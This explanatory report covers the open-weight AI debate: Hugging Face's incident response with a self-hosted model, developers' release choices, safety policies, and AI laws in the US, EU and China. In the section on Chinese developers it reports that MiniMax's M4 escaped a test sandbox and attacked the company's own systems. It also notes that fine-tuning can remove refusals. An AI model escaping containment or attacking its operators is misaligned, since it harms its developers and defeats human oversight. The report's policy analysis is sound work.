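To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and a filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It finished the analysis in hours, though it says such work would usually take days, and did so without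 sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

As with the attacks, the question here is what the open model added. A hosted model with looser rules for approved defenders would have avoided the filters, and OpenAI already offers a more permissive model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Hugging Face would have needed approval before the emergency. Even with approval, it would have had to send its credentials to an outside company, which might well have been the one whose models had just broken in.

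Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before anything goes wrong. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises security teams not to assume their tools will accept real attack material.

This was a company using an open model on its own servers, so a ban on business use of Chinese models could have prevented it, but a rule about home computers would not have affected it. Smaller organisations are in a harder position. Under Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for a victim without a large server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines, but neither reader offered a test.

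Closed models have helped defenders as well. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai objects to leaving such tools with a select group and argues that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have them too. A head start for a few large organisations protects everyone who uses the software they repair, if those users install the repairs. The inspections in South Korea suggest that many don't, and a small bank with a capable model on its own network might at least discover which repairs it has missed.

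### What lawful users would lose

Korean banks also show how confidentiality can be a reason to run models locally. Network separation rules limit the banks' use of outside AI services, and Lee reports that regulators have been discussing since June whether to relax the rules so that banks can use these services for security. A model running inside the bank could do some of the same work without connecting to an outside service. Lawyers and doctors have a similar reason to keep client files and patient notes on their own machines. A contract can forbid a hosting company to keep or read the data, but they still have to trust the company to obey and to avoid being hacked. With a local model, they only have to secure machines that already hold the files.

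A broad restriction would take away researchers' ability to repeat an experiment exactly. Someone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same test on the same model in five years, while a hosted model may have changed or disappeared by then. Some safety research can't be done through a hosted service. For example, a researcher has to fine-tune a model to find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, and AISI says part of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights. The restriction would leave such work mainly to the developers, whose claims outsiders most need to check.

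Low cost is a good argument for publishing weights, but as an argument for running them at home it applies mostly to small models. AISI compared Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices for hosted use, each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a small model on a laptop you already own costs little more than the electricity, but an expensive workstation that sits idle most of the day can easily cost more per answer than a hosting company would charge.

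Independence from a supplier matters to a business that has built a product on one model, since the provider can raise its prices or retire the model. It also matters to countries without a frontier developer, which would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. With published weights, a university or ministry can adapt a model to the local language and keep using it after a political quarrel. These countries still need chips and will probably have to get their next model from abroad, so their independence only covers models they have already downloaded.

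How much of this a restriction would destroy depends on the size of the models it covers. A lawyer who wants document summaries may manage well with a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and would hardly be affected by a limit on the largest models. Such a limit would immediately affect researchers who study dangerous abilities and countries that want models close to the frontier.

Nobody has a good count of these users. The 410,000 monthly downloads of GLM-5.3 include repeat and automated downloads, and nobody can see whether the files are used for ordinary work or crime once they are on a private machine. Critics of a restriction therefore can't reliably estimate how much it would harm ordinary users, and its supporters can't say how many attacks it would stop.

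### Why biology needs a separate judgement

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI uses outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. It also reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. An attacker with good advice would still need materials and practical skill, so these results don't give the probability of an attack.

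Defenders can't use the lag in the same way either, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes. A few months of restricted access that work tolerably well against hacking could achieve almost nothing in biology. Defenders also may not know in advance which virus to prepare for.

The record of incidents is less useful here as well, because biological attacks are so rare that a quiet period proves little. Suppose that capable open models have been available for two years and nobody has used one in such an attack. If attacks happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in two years is

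e^(−2r)

If attacks occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the probability of seeing none in two years is e^(−2r), which falls to 5 per cent only when r reaches about 1.5. By the usual statistical standard, two years without an attack would therefore be compatible with an underlying rate of three attacks every two years. For biology, a decision to publish or restrict has to rest mainly on tests of what the altered model can do and on expert judgement about the remaining obstacles, because a disaster could happen before the record gives a clear answer.

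## Deciding whether to publish: what developers have done and why

For years developers routinely published their models' weights. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) traces the practice from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to OpenAI's GPT-1 in June 2018. These models had little commercial value and could do little harm, so nobody gained much by withholding them. Since 2019 both the value and the possible harm have grown, and developers have had to decide what to publish for each model. Many of their decisions fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

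### The choices between open and closed

A developer that keeps its weights private retains control and can sell access, while publishing them without conditions brings wide adoption and free improvements. There are four common compromises.

In a staged release, the developer starts with a weaker version or a small group of users and looks for misuse before releasing a stronger version or widening access. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and does little harm if the fears turn out to be wrong. But the developer learns from this only if it can observe what people do with the model, and a weak version may reveal little about what a stronger one would make possible.

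A developer can also give the full model only to users it has vetted. If it sends them the files instead of hosting the model, it has to trust every user. Vetting tends to favour large, well-known organisations over small clinics or students. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which is critical of restrictions, argues that controlling one provider may only determine who gets an ability easily and who has to find it elsewhere.

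Many companies publish a small model and sell a larger one. The small one attracts researchers and hobbyists without competing much with the paid product, and it can usually do less damage. It still needs its own tests, since distillation can give a small model some of a large one's skills.

Finally, a developer can publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Such a licence influences companies that have lawyers and could face losses for breaking its terms. Google's terms for its first Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot reach a copy on a disconnected laptop.

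Developers often combine these methods. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights two weeks later.

### Two early attempts at partial release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. At first it released only a version less than a tenth that size, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. Over the next nine months it released two intermediate versions and then the full model. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text, whether extremists could fine-tune it and how well software could detect its output.

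In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its full version in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Critics took this as proof that the original warning had been exaggerated, but it is also what one would expect if the precaution was sensible and the danger turned out to be small. OpenAI's control over this level of ability lasted only six months, until two people with a modest budget caught up. The full GPT-2 takes up 3 GB at 16 bits, so a modern phone can run it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the decision as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases.

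Meta tried vetting in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't stop them spreading. By mid-March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had written llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a MacBook, and a Stanford team had turned the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600.

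A leak was always likely. Suppose that Meta approved 1,000 people and that each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on the files (both figures are invented). If they acted independently, the chance of at least one leak would have been

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Vetting can therefore protect a hosted model much better than a file. Two American senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to complain about the weak protection. The following month Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed most commercial uses but required a separate agreement from services with more than 700 million monthly users.

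### Meta's case for openness and its change of course

In a July 2024 letter released with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's reasons for publishing its models. Some were commercial. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing them didn't undercut Meta's revenue. Meta also didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform, as it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps, and it expected outside developers to improve tools that it used.

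In the letter, Zuckerberg also defended open release on safety grounds. He argued that many people can examine an open model and find its faults, and that if capable models are widespread, large institutions with more computing power can keep small malicious groups in check. He added that keeping models closed would do little to stop China from getting them, because its spies could steal the weights. These safety arguments would apply to any developer, whereas the commercial ones explain why Meta in particular was willing to act on them.

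The tone had changed by July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in a shorter letter about "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would not publish a model if a change in its abilities made this irresponsible. Meta's business was also changing. In June 2025 it had spent $14.3 billion on 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. When Meta launched Muse Spark in 2026, it kept the weights closed and gave selected customers a private preview of a service for developers.

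Caution and the wish to sell access would each have led Meta to keep Muse Spark closed, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more. The 2024 letter's argument for openness rested partly on Meta not selling access to its models, and by July 2026 Meta was selling it.

Meta then changed course again. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, which people can run at home, and promised to release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an accompanying essay of more than 6,000 words in which Zuckerberg sets Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety, which is a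 shorter form of the 2024 argument. The essay, as quoted in Fortune (2026), also includes his request to remove hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete, which would help Meta's business.

### OpenAI reopens while Anthropic holds back

OpenAI returned to open weights under competitive pressure from China. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone there agreed and that open source wasn't the company's top priority. In July, OpenAI postponed releasing its open model to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

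OpenAI published gpt-oss the next month, after an altered version tested below the company's "High" danger level. Altman said the aim was "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible", Fortune reported. He hoped the release would enable new kinds of research, and he wanted the world to build on American technology "based on democratic values". Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed, so releasing gpt-oss did little harm to its business of selling frontier models. The release also gave people a capable model they could run on a laptop.

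Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. In April 2026 it also withheld the hosted version of Mythos Preview from the general public. According to the R Street Institute, the model found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

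The arrangement gained some time, even though, according to Lambert, members of a Discord chat group got unauthorised access to Mythos while it was still in its most limited preview. They didn't get the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access. The head start ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later.

Governments soon intervened in hosted releases too, in ways that would not have worked for published weights. Compliance Week reports that American export controls interrupted access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for 18 days in early summer. Mythos returned first, for approved American organisations, and Fable became available worldwide on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and opened it to everyone on 9 July after more testing.

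### Other American open models

Google has divided its models the same way since February 2024, publishing the small Gemma models and selling access to the large Gemini ones. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* compares Muse Glimmer with Gemma 4 31B, which has almost the same number of parameters. Both fit on a good laptop when quantised. This policy works well for someone who only wants to run a model at home, as long as Google keeps updating the small models.

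Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Axios expects that the company may decide case by case whether to release the weights of later models.

Reflection AI has the most at stake in openness because it has no large closed product. Its Beam model came out on 16 October. FutureSearch ranks Beam 11th of 12 open-weight models on one index of general ability and estimates that the company spends about $150 million a month on rented computing. Beam's marginal risk is probably low because so many stronger open models are available, and Reflection has made a similar argument in Washington. Lambert cites a report that its representative told officials in June that open models should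 be exempt from a planned testing programme depending on their capabilities. Such an exemption would also have helped the company.

### Chinese developers become more cautious

Chinese companies have published the strongest open-weight models for most of the past two years, with their government's encouragement. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that open weights also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for and help make up for a shortage of computing power. Moonshot, for example, lacked capacity when it launched Kimi K3. Adoption brings improvements too. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026).

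It is less clear how developers can make money from open models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found several strategies but were uncertain whether they would last. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs suggested that developers could charge cloud companies for hosting their open models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). People running a model at home wouldn't necessarily have to pay under such a licence. Moonshot had already put stricter terms on K3's weights than on its code.

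Some companies kept their best models closed long before hacking became a concern. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service while publishing smaller Qwen models, which is an ordinary commercial choice for a developer that earns money from its largest model. Alibaba still publishes smaller models. TechNode reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which needs about 18 GB at 4 bits, on the same day it published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

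The newer restrictions do involve safety. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, launched the 2.7-trillion-parameter model M4 in early December 2026. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and broken some published encryption schemes. In testing, it also escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax delayed releasing the weights and limited some abilities in the public version. It will offer the full version only to a small number of approved research institutions in China.

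How much this protects depends on whether MiniMax kept the relevant training out of the public version or only taught the model to refuse.

Limiting access to approved domestic institutions also fits what Cheung and Wang describe as Beijing's emerging policy: basic models released freely, frontier models put through a security review, and the most sensitive models restricted to domestic use. So politics can be a third motive, alongside safety and business. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a report that the Commerce Ministry had discussed curbs on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. In October, it saw a possible turn away from open weights in Beijing's draft export controls. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) took the draft as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, not that it is doing so now.

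The evidence doesn't yet show a general retreat from open-weight release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people have predicted one since January 2025, but releases have continued. GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, was published after the July meeting. Developers now delay their strongest models and attach conditions to them, but still release small ones much as before.

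### What the written policies would stop

Several developers now have a written policy that says when they would hold a model back. Three of them have had to apply to open weights:

| Policy | What triggers a limit | Who decides | Known effect on open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, as applied to gpt-oss in 2025 | An altered version reaches "High" in a tracked danger | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Delay for tests, then publication |
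| Meta's second framework | The model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe and safeguards are not sufficient | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | Publication of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open |
| DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 | The model matches the best open models, or the frontier, in a risk area | Ethics committee for the two upper tiers | Too recent to have one |

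Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Testers usually assess a version of the model that has tools but no safeguards. Two executives then assign one of three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical. If the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, Meta says it will release the model only once safeguards are in place and shown to work. This test is broader than the one in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, which was whether the model would "uniquely" enable the catastrophe.

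Meta says it applies the same standards to open and closed releases, but a filter on its servers can count as a safeguard only for a closed model. Meta promises to update its risk report when it opens a model that had been closed, so a reader can check whether the update still relies on anything that users can remove. Verdict reports that Meta assessed Muse Glimmer specifically for open release.

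People with an interest in the outcome decide whether to publish. Meta's chief AI officer oversees the whole process, supervises the director of alignment and risk, and also leads the building of the models. The board has oversight and staff can report violations anonymously, but no one outside the company has to approve the decision.

DeepSeek's policy draws its lines by comparison with other companies' models. It considers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, so a model can be in a low tier for one and a high tier for another. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers:

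- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish them after a safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need further analysis, protective measures and the ethics committee's approval.
- L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek can publish the weights only with written evidence that the remaining risk is well below its "red lines", and the committee must again approve.

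The committee has at least seven members from management, product, operations, security, legal and other teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model meant for open release must be tested without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. This is a better test than counting refusals in the official app, but a weaker one than OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous through training.

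Suppose, with invented scores, that the best open model scores 50 on hacking and the frontier is at 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor releases an open model that scores 65 the next day, DeepSeek's model moves to L1, although its capabilities haven't changed. Unless the assessment of L1 models also includes a fixed limit, the policy has the same weakness as other uses of marginal risk, because total risk can keep rising.

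None of these policies is publicly known to have permanently stopped a release of weights. The models may not have been dangerous enough, or the policies' thresholds may be too lenient. Some cases may also be unknown, because a company that shelves a model has little reason to announce it. Safety concerns do sometimes change a developer's plans. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards in 2026 and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. But those decisions concerned training, and both companies sell closed models.

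### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Developers have sometimes given both commercial and safety reasons for withholding a model. When OpenAI launched its paid service for GPT-3 in June 2020 without publishing the weights, it said that selling access would help pay for research, that most outsiders couldn't afford to run so large a model, and that a hosted service would make it easier to respond to misuse. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld even basic technical details, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI didn't say in either case which reason would have been enough by itself.

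DeepSeek says it stays open mostly for the public's benefit, citing research, economic innovation, transparency and stronger defences for society. It also gains users and attention from its releases. The benefits or dangers a company cites can be real even when it profits from the decision they support.

The amount of money a decision costs a developer is often more informative than the developer's explanation. Anthropic sells access to its models, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the weights closed anyway, so its closed weights are weak evidence of how strongly it believes the safety argument. Limiting access to the hosted Mythos Preview is better evidence because it meant turning away paying customers, although the publicity may have made up for some of the loss. Similarly, Meta gave up little revenue with its 2024 releases because it didn't sell access to its models. Muse Spark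 Open costs it more because customers can now get the model from other hosts, though the licence terms limit the loss.

DeepSeek's policy will be harder to keep if one of its flagship models matches the best models at hacking. Its strategy depends on the adoption that publishing would bring, and mostly its own staff would decide whether the safety margin is large enough. 刘 doubts that companies can be relied on to keep such promises when safety and profit conflict.

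## Reading a rule: which models and which people it covers

A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes, so people who want a firmer limit look to the law. Press reports often say that an AI law "covers open models" without explaining which models are big or capable enough to count, or who has to do anything about them. Four questions bring this out for any rule:

1. What measure sets the line? Most laws use the computing spent on training, sometimes combined with the developer's costs or revenue. A few use what the model can do in tests.

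2. Are open weights exempt? An exemption may be complete, or it may remove only some of the paperwork.

3. Do duties pass to people who modify a model? If they do, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model could in principle become its legal developer.

4. Does somebody who merely runs the model have any duty?

### Counting the computing used in training

Laws that measure training count arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations). A simple formula gives a good estimate for an ordinary language model:

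training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token in the training text, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

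The European Union draws its main line at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American laws draw theirs at 10²⁶, which is ten times higher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 33 billion | 36 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ | 71% | 7% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

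The largest Llama model of 2024 is well over the European threshold and well under the American one. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 200 GB, so it fits on one of the high-end workstations described earlier.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion of these, so its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Exceeding 10²⁶ would take more than 160 trillion tokens, an enormous amount of text. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, may therefore fall below the compute threshold in every American law that has one.

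The formula covers only the computer's reading of training text. In later stages a model often practises by producing long answers, and this can take as much computing or more. Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks on one stage of training Beam. If each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 30 per cent of that, the stage alone took

10,500 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (2.4 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

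With Beam's 23 billion active parameters, Reflection would have needed about 140 trillion tokens for the formula to give the same result. This estimate relies on rough assumptions about the chips, but it shows why a regulator has to specify which stages count.

### The answers for seven rules

| Rule and status | What sets the line | Open weights exempt? | Duties for modifiers | Duties for mere users |
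|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No | Only if their own training crosses the line | None |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | No | Yes, after fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost above $10 million | None |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Only if their own training crosses the line | None |
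| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Close to California's | No | Close to California's | None |
| EU AI Act (model rules in force since August 2025) | 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for strict ones, plus designation by capability | Partly, but not from the strict duties | Yes, if the new training exceeds a third of the original | None for purely personal use, some for businesses |
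| US order and framework of 2026 (voluntary) | A classified test of hacking ability | Yes, for American models | None reported | None |
| White House Accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | "Frontier" models, with no number reported | No exemption reported | None reported | None |

None of these rules imposes a duty on a private person who only runs a model at home. They could still change which models that person can download in the future, and some are much more likely to do so than others.

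### From the 2023 order to California's vetoed bill

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model above the compute threshold, and to report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. The threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The order didn't ban publishing weights, but it called for a study of the question, which became NTIA's report.

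California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Developers would have had to test whether a covered model could cause, or materially help someone cause, a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill included a rough test of marginal risk, since it didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

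Developers of open models objected most to two provisions. One required a developer to be able to shut its model down completely. Critics read the early drafts as covering every copy, including those on other people's computers, which no publisher of weights could shut down. Wiener then narrowed the requirement to training runs and copies under the developer's own control. This met the objection, but the provision would then do nothing about a model already published.

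The provision on derivatives was harder to fix. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. It remained responsible for a modified copy until somebody fine-tuned that copy with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute and money, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every copy modified in this way. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that no developer can foresee everything others will do with its model, and that the bill would discourage companies from sharing their work.

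Li's objection is convincing for uses that nobody could have predicted. It is weaker for dangers that a developer could find by fine-tuning the model before release, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. The bill also required "reasonable care", not a guarantee. But if a model could help someone cause mass deaths once its refusals were removed, it is hard to see which safeguard would have satisfied the bill. SB 1047 would probably have worked as a ban on publishing such a model, while requiring only tests and paperwork for a harmless one.

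Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Disclosure in California and New York

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but drops the provisions on shutdown and derivatives. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

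The law counts giving others a model to copy or modify as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the report. Developers are still free to publish, because the law's requirement to secure weights applies only to unreleased ones. Someone who fine-tunes a published model takes on these duties only if their own computing reaches 10²⁶ FLOP.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version forbade large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered any model, whatever its size, that was distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The amended act relies on published frameworks and incident reports, with a 72-hour deadline for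 most incidents.

Neither state law would have prevented the release of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, even if both models had been above the threshold. The laws give outsiders more information about a developer's tests and make it easier to catch a company that breaks its own promises. A startup with a very capable open model and little revenue would have to disclose much less to the public than Google or Meta does.

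### The European Union's two tiers

The EU AI Act covers smaller models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example above qualifies, although it runs on a laptop. Its developer must prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

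Open-source models are exempt from the technical documents but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and a description of its design, and the licence must let people freely use, change and share the model. An open-weight model can therefore miss the exemption because of its licence. The guidelines exclude licences that restrict use by scale or require a separate commercial agreement. Beam's Apache licence should qualify, but Muse Spark Open's probably doesn't, because it sets special terms for companies with more than $20 million in revenue.

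The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption doesn't apply to it. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model this way because of its abilities or number of users, which partly addresses Newsom's complaint about compute thresholds.

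What about people who fine-tune? According to the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing spent on the original. Duties then cover only the change. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, going through them three times, uses about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

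This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing that would trigger any duty. It could still be enough to remove the model's refusals, so a rule based on the amount of computing used misses the modification that matters most for safety. A rule that covered this modification would also cover thousands of amateurs, most of them doing something harmless.

The Act also exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of a "deployer", its word for somebody who uses an AI system. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not on where the model runs. A freelancer who runs a model on a personal laptop to sort job applicants for a client is acting professionally, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

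Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer could comply by closing its download page and asking hosts to remove their copies, but the Act would not require a private person who already had the files to delete them.

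### Washington's voluntary review

The United States has no comparable federal law. It has an executive order, a framework that the public cannot read, and an agreement with six companies.

The order, dated 2 June 2026, defines the models it covers by their capability. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both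 a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The order doesn't mention open weights. By its own terms, its section on frontier models can't be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for "development, publication, release, or distribution", a phrase broad enough to include posting weights. The order relies on existing criminal law to deal with people who misuse AI, and it tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting those who use AI to break into computers. Such a prosecution depends on what the person did, whether the model ran on a laptop or in a data centre.

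Officials described the framework that implements the order to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework asks for tests only of closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities and exempts American companies' open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the policy would not apply to any open-weight models. The accounts differ on whether Chinese open models are formally exempt, but a review limited to closed American models would not cover them in either case. Officials have considered separate measures against Chinese models.

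The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials at the meeting said they were considering extending the framework to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites American press reports that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump.

Nobody outside the process can check these accounts against the text. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to President Trump asking him to release it (ARI, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next day that it had not been released. The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. Officials have defended the secrecy on national security grounds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted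 by Mitchell, accepts that the government may have good reasons to classify the tests, but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

That distinction is sensible because an attacker could learn something from the exact test questions but very little from knowing whether open models are exempt. A developer needs to know about the exemption before it spends money on training. Ramkumar reports that makers of closed models and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, and that executives think it would be risky to skip the voluntary review. A company that can't tell where the threshold is therefore has a reason to submit models that may well fall below it.

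Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The Accord adds no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

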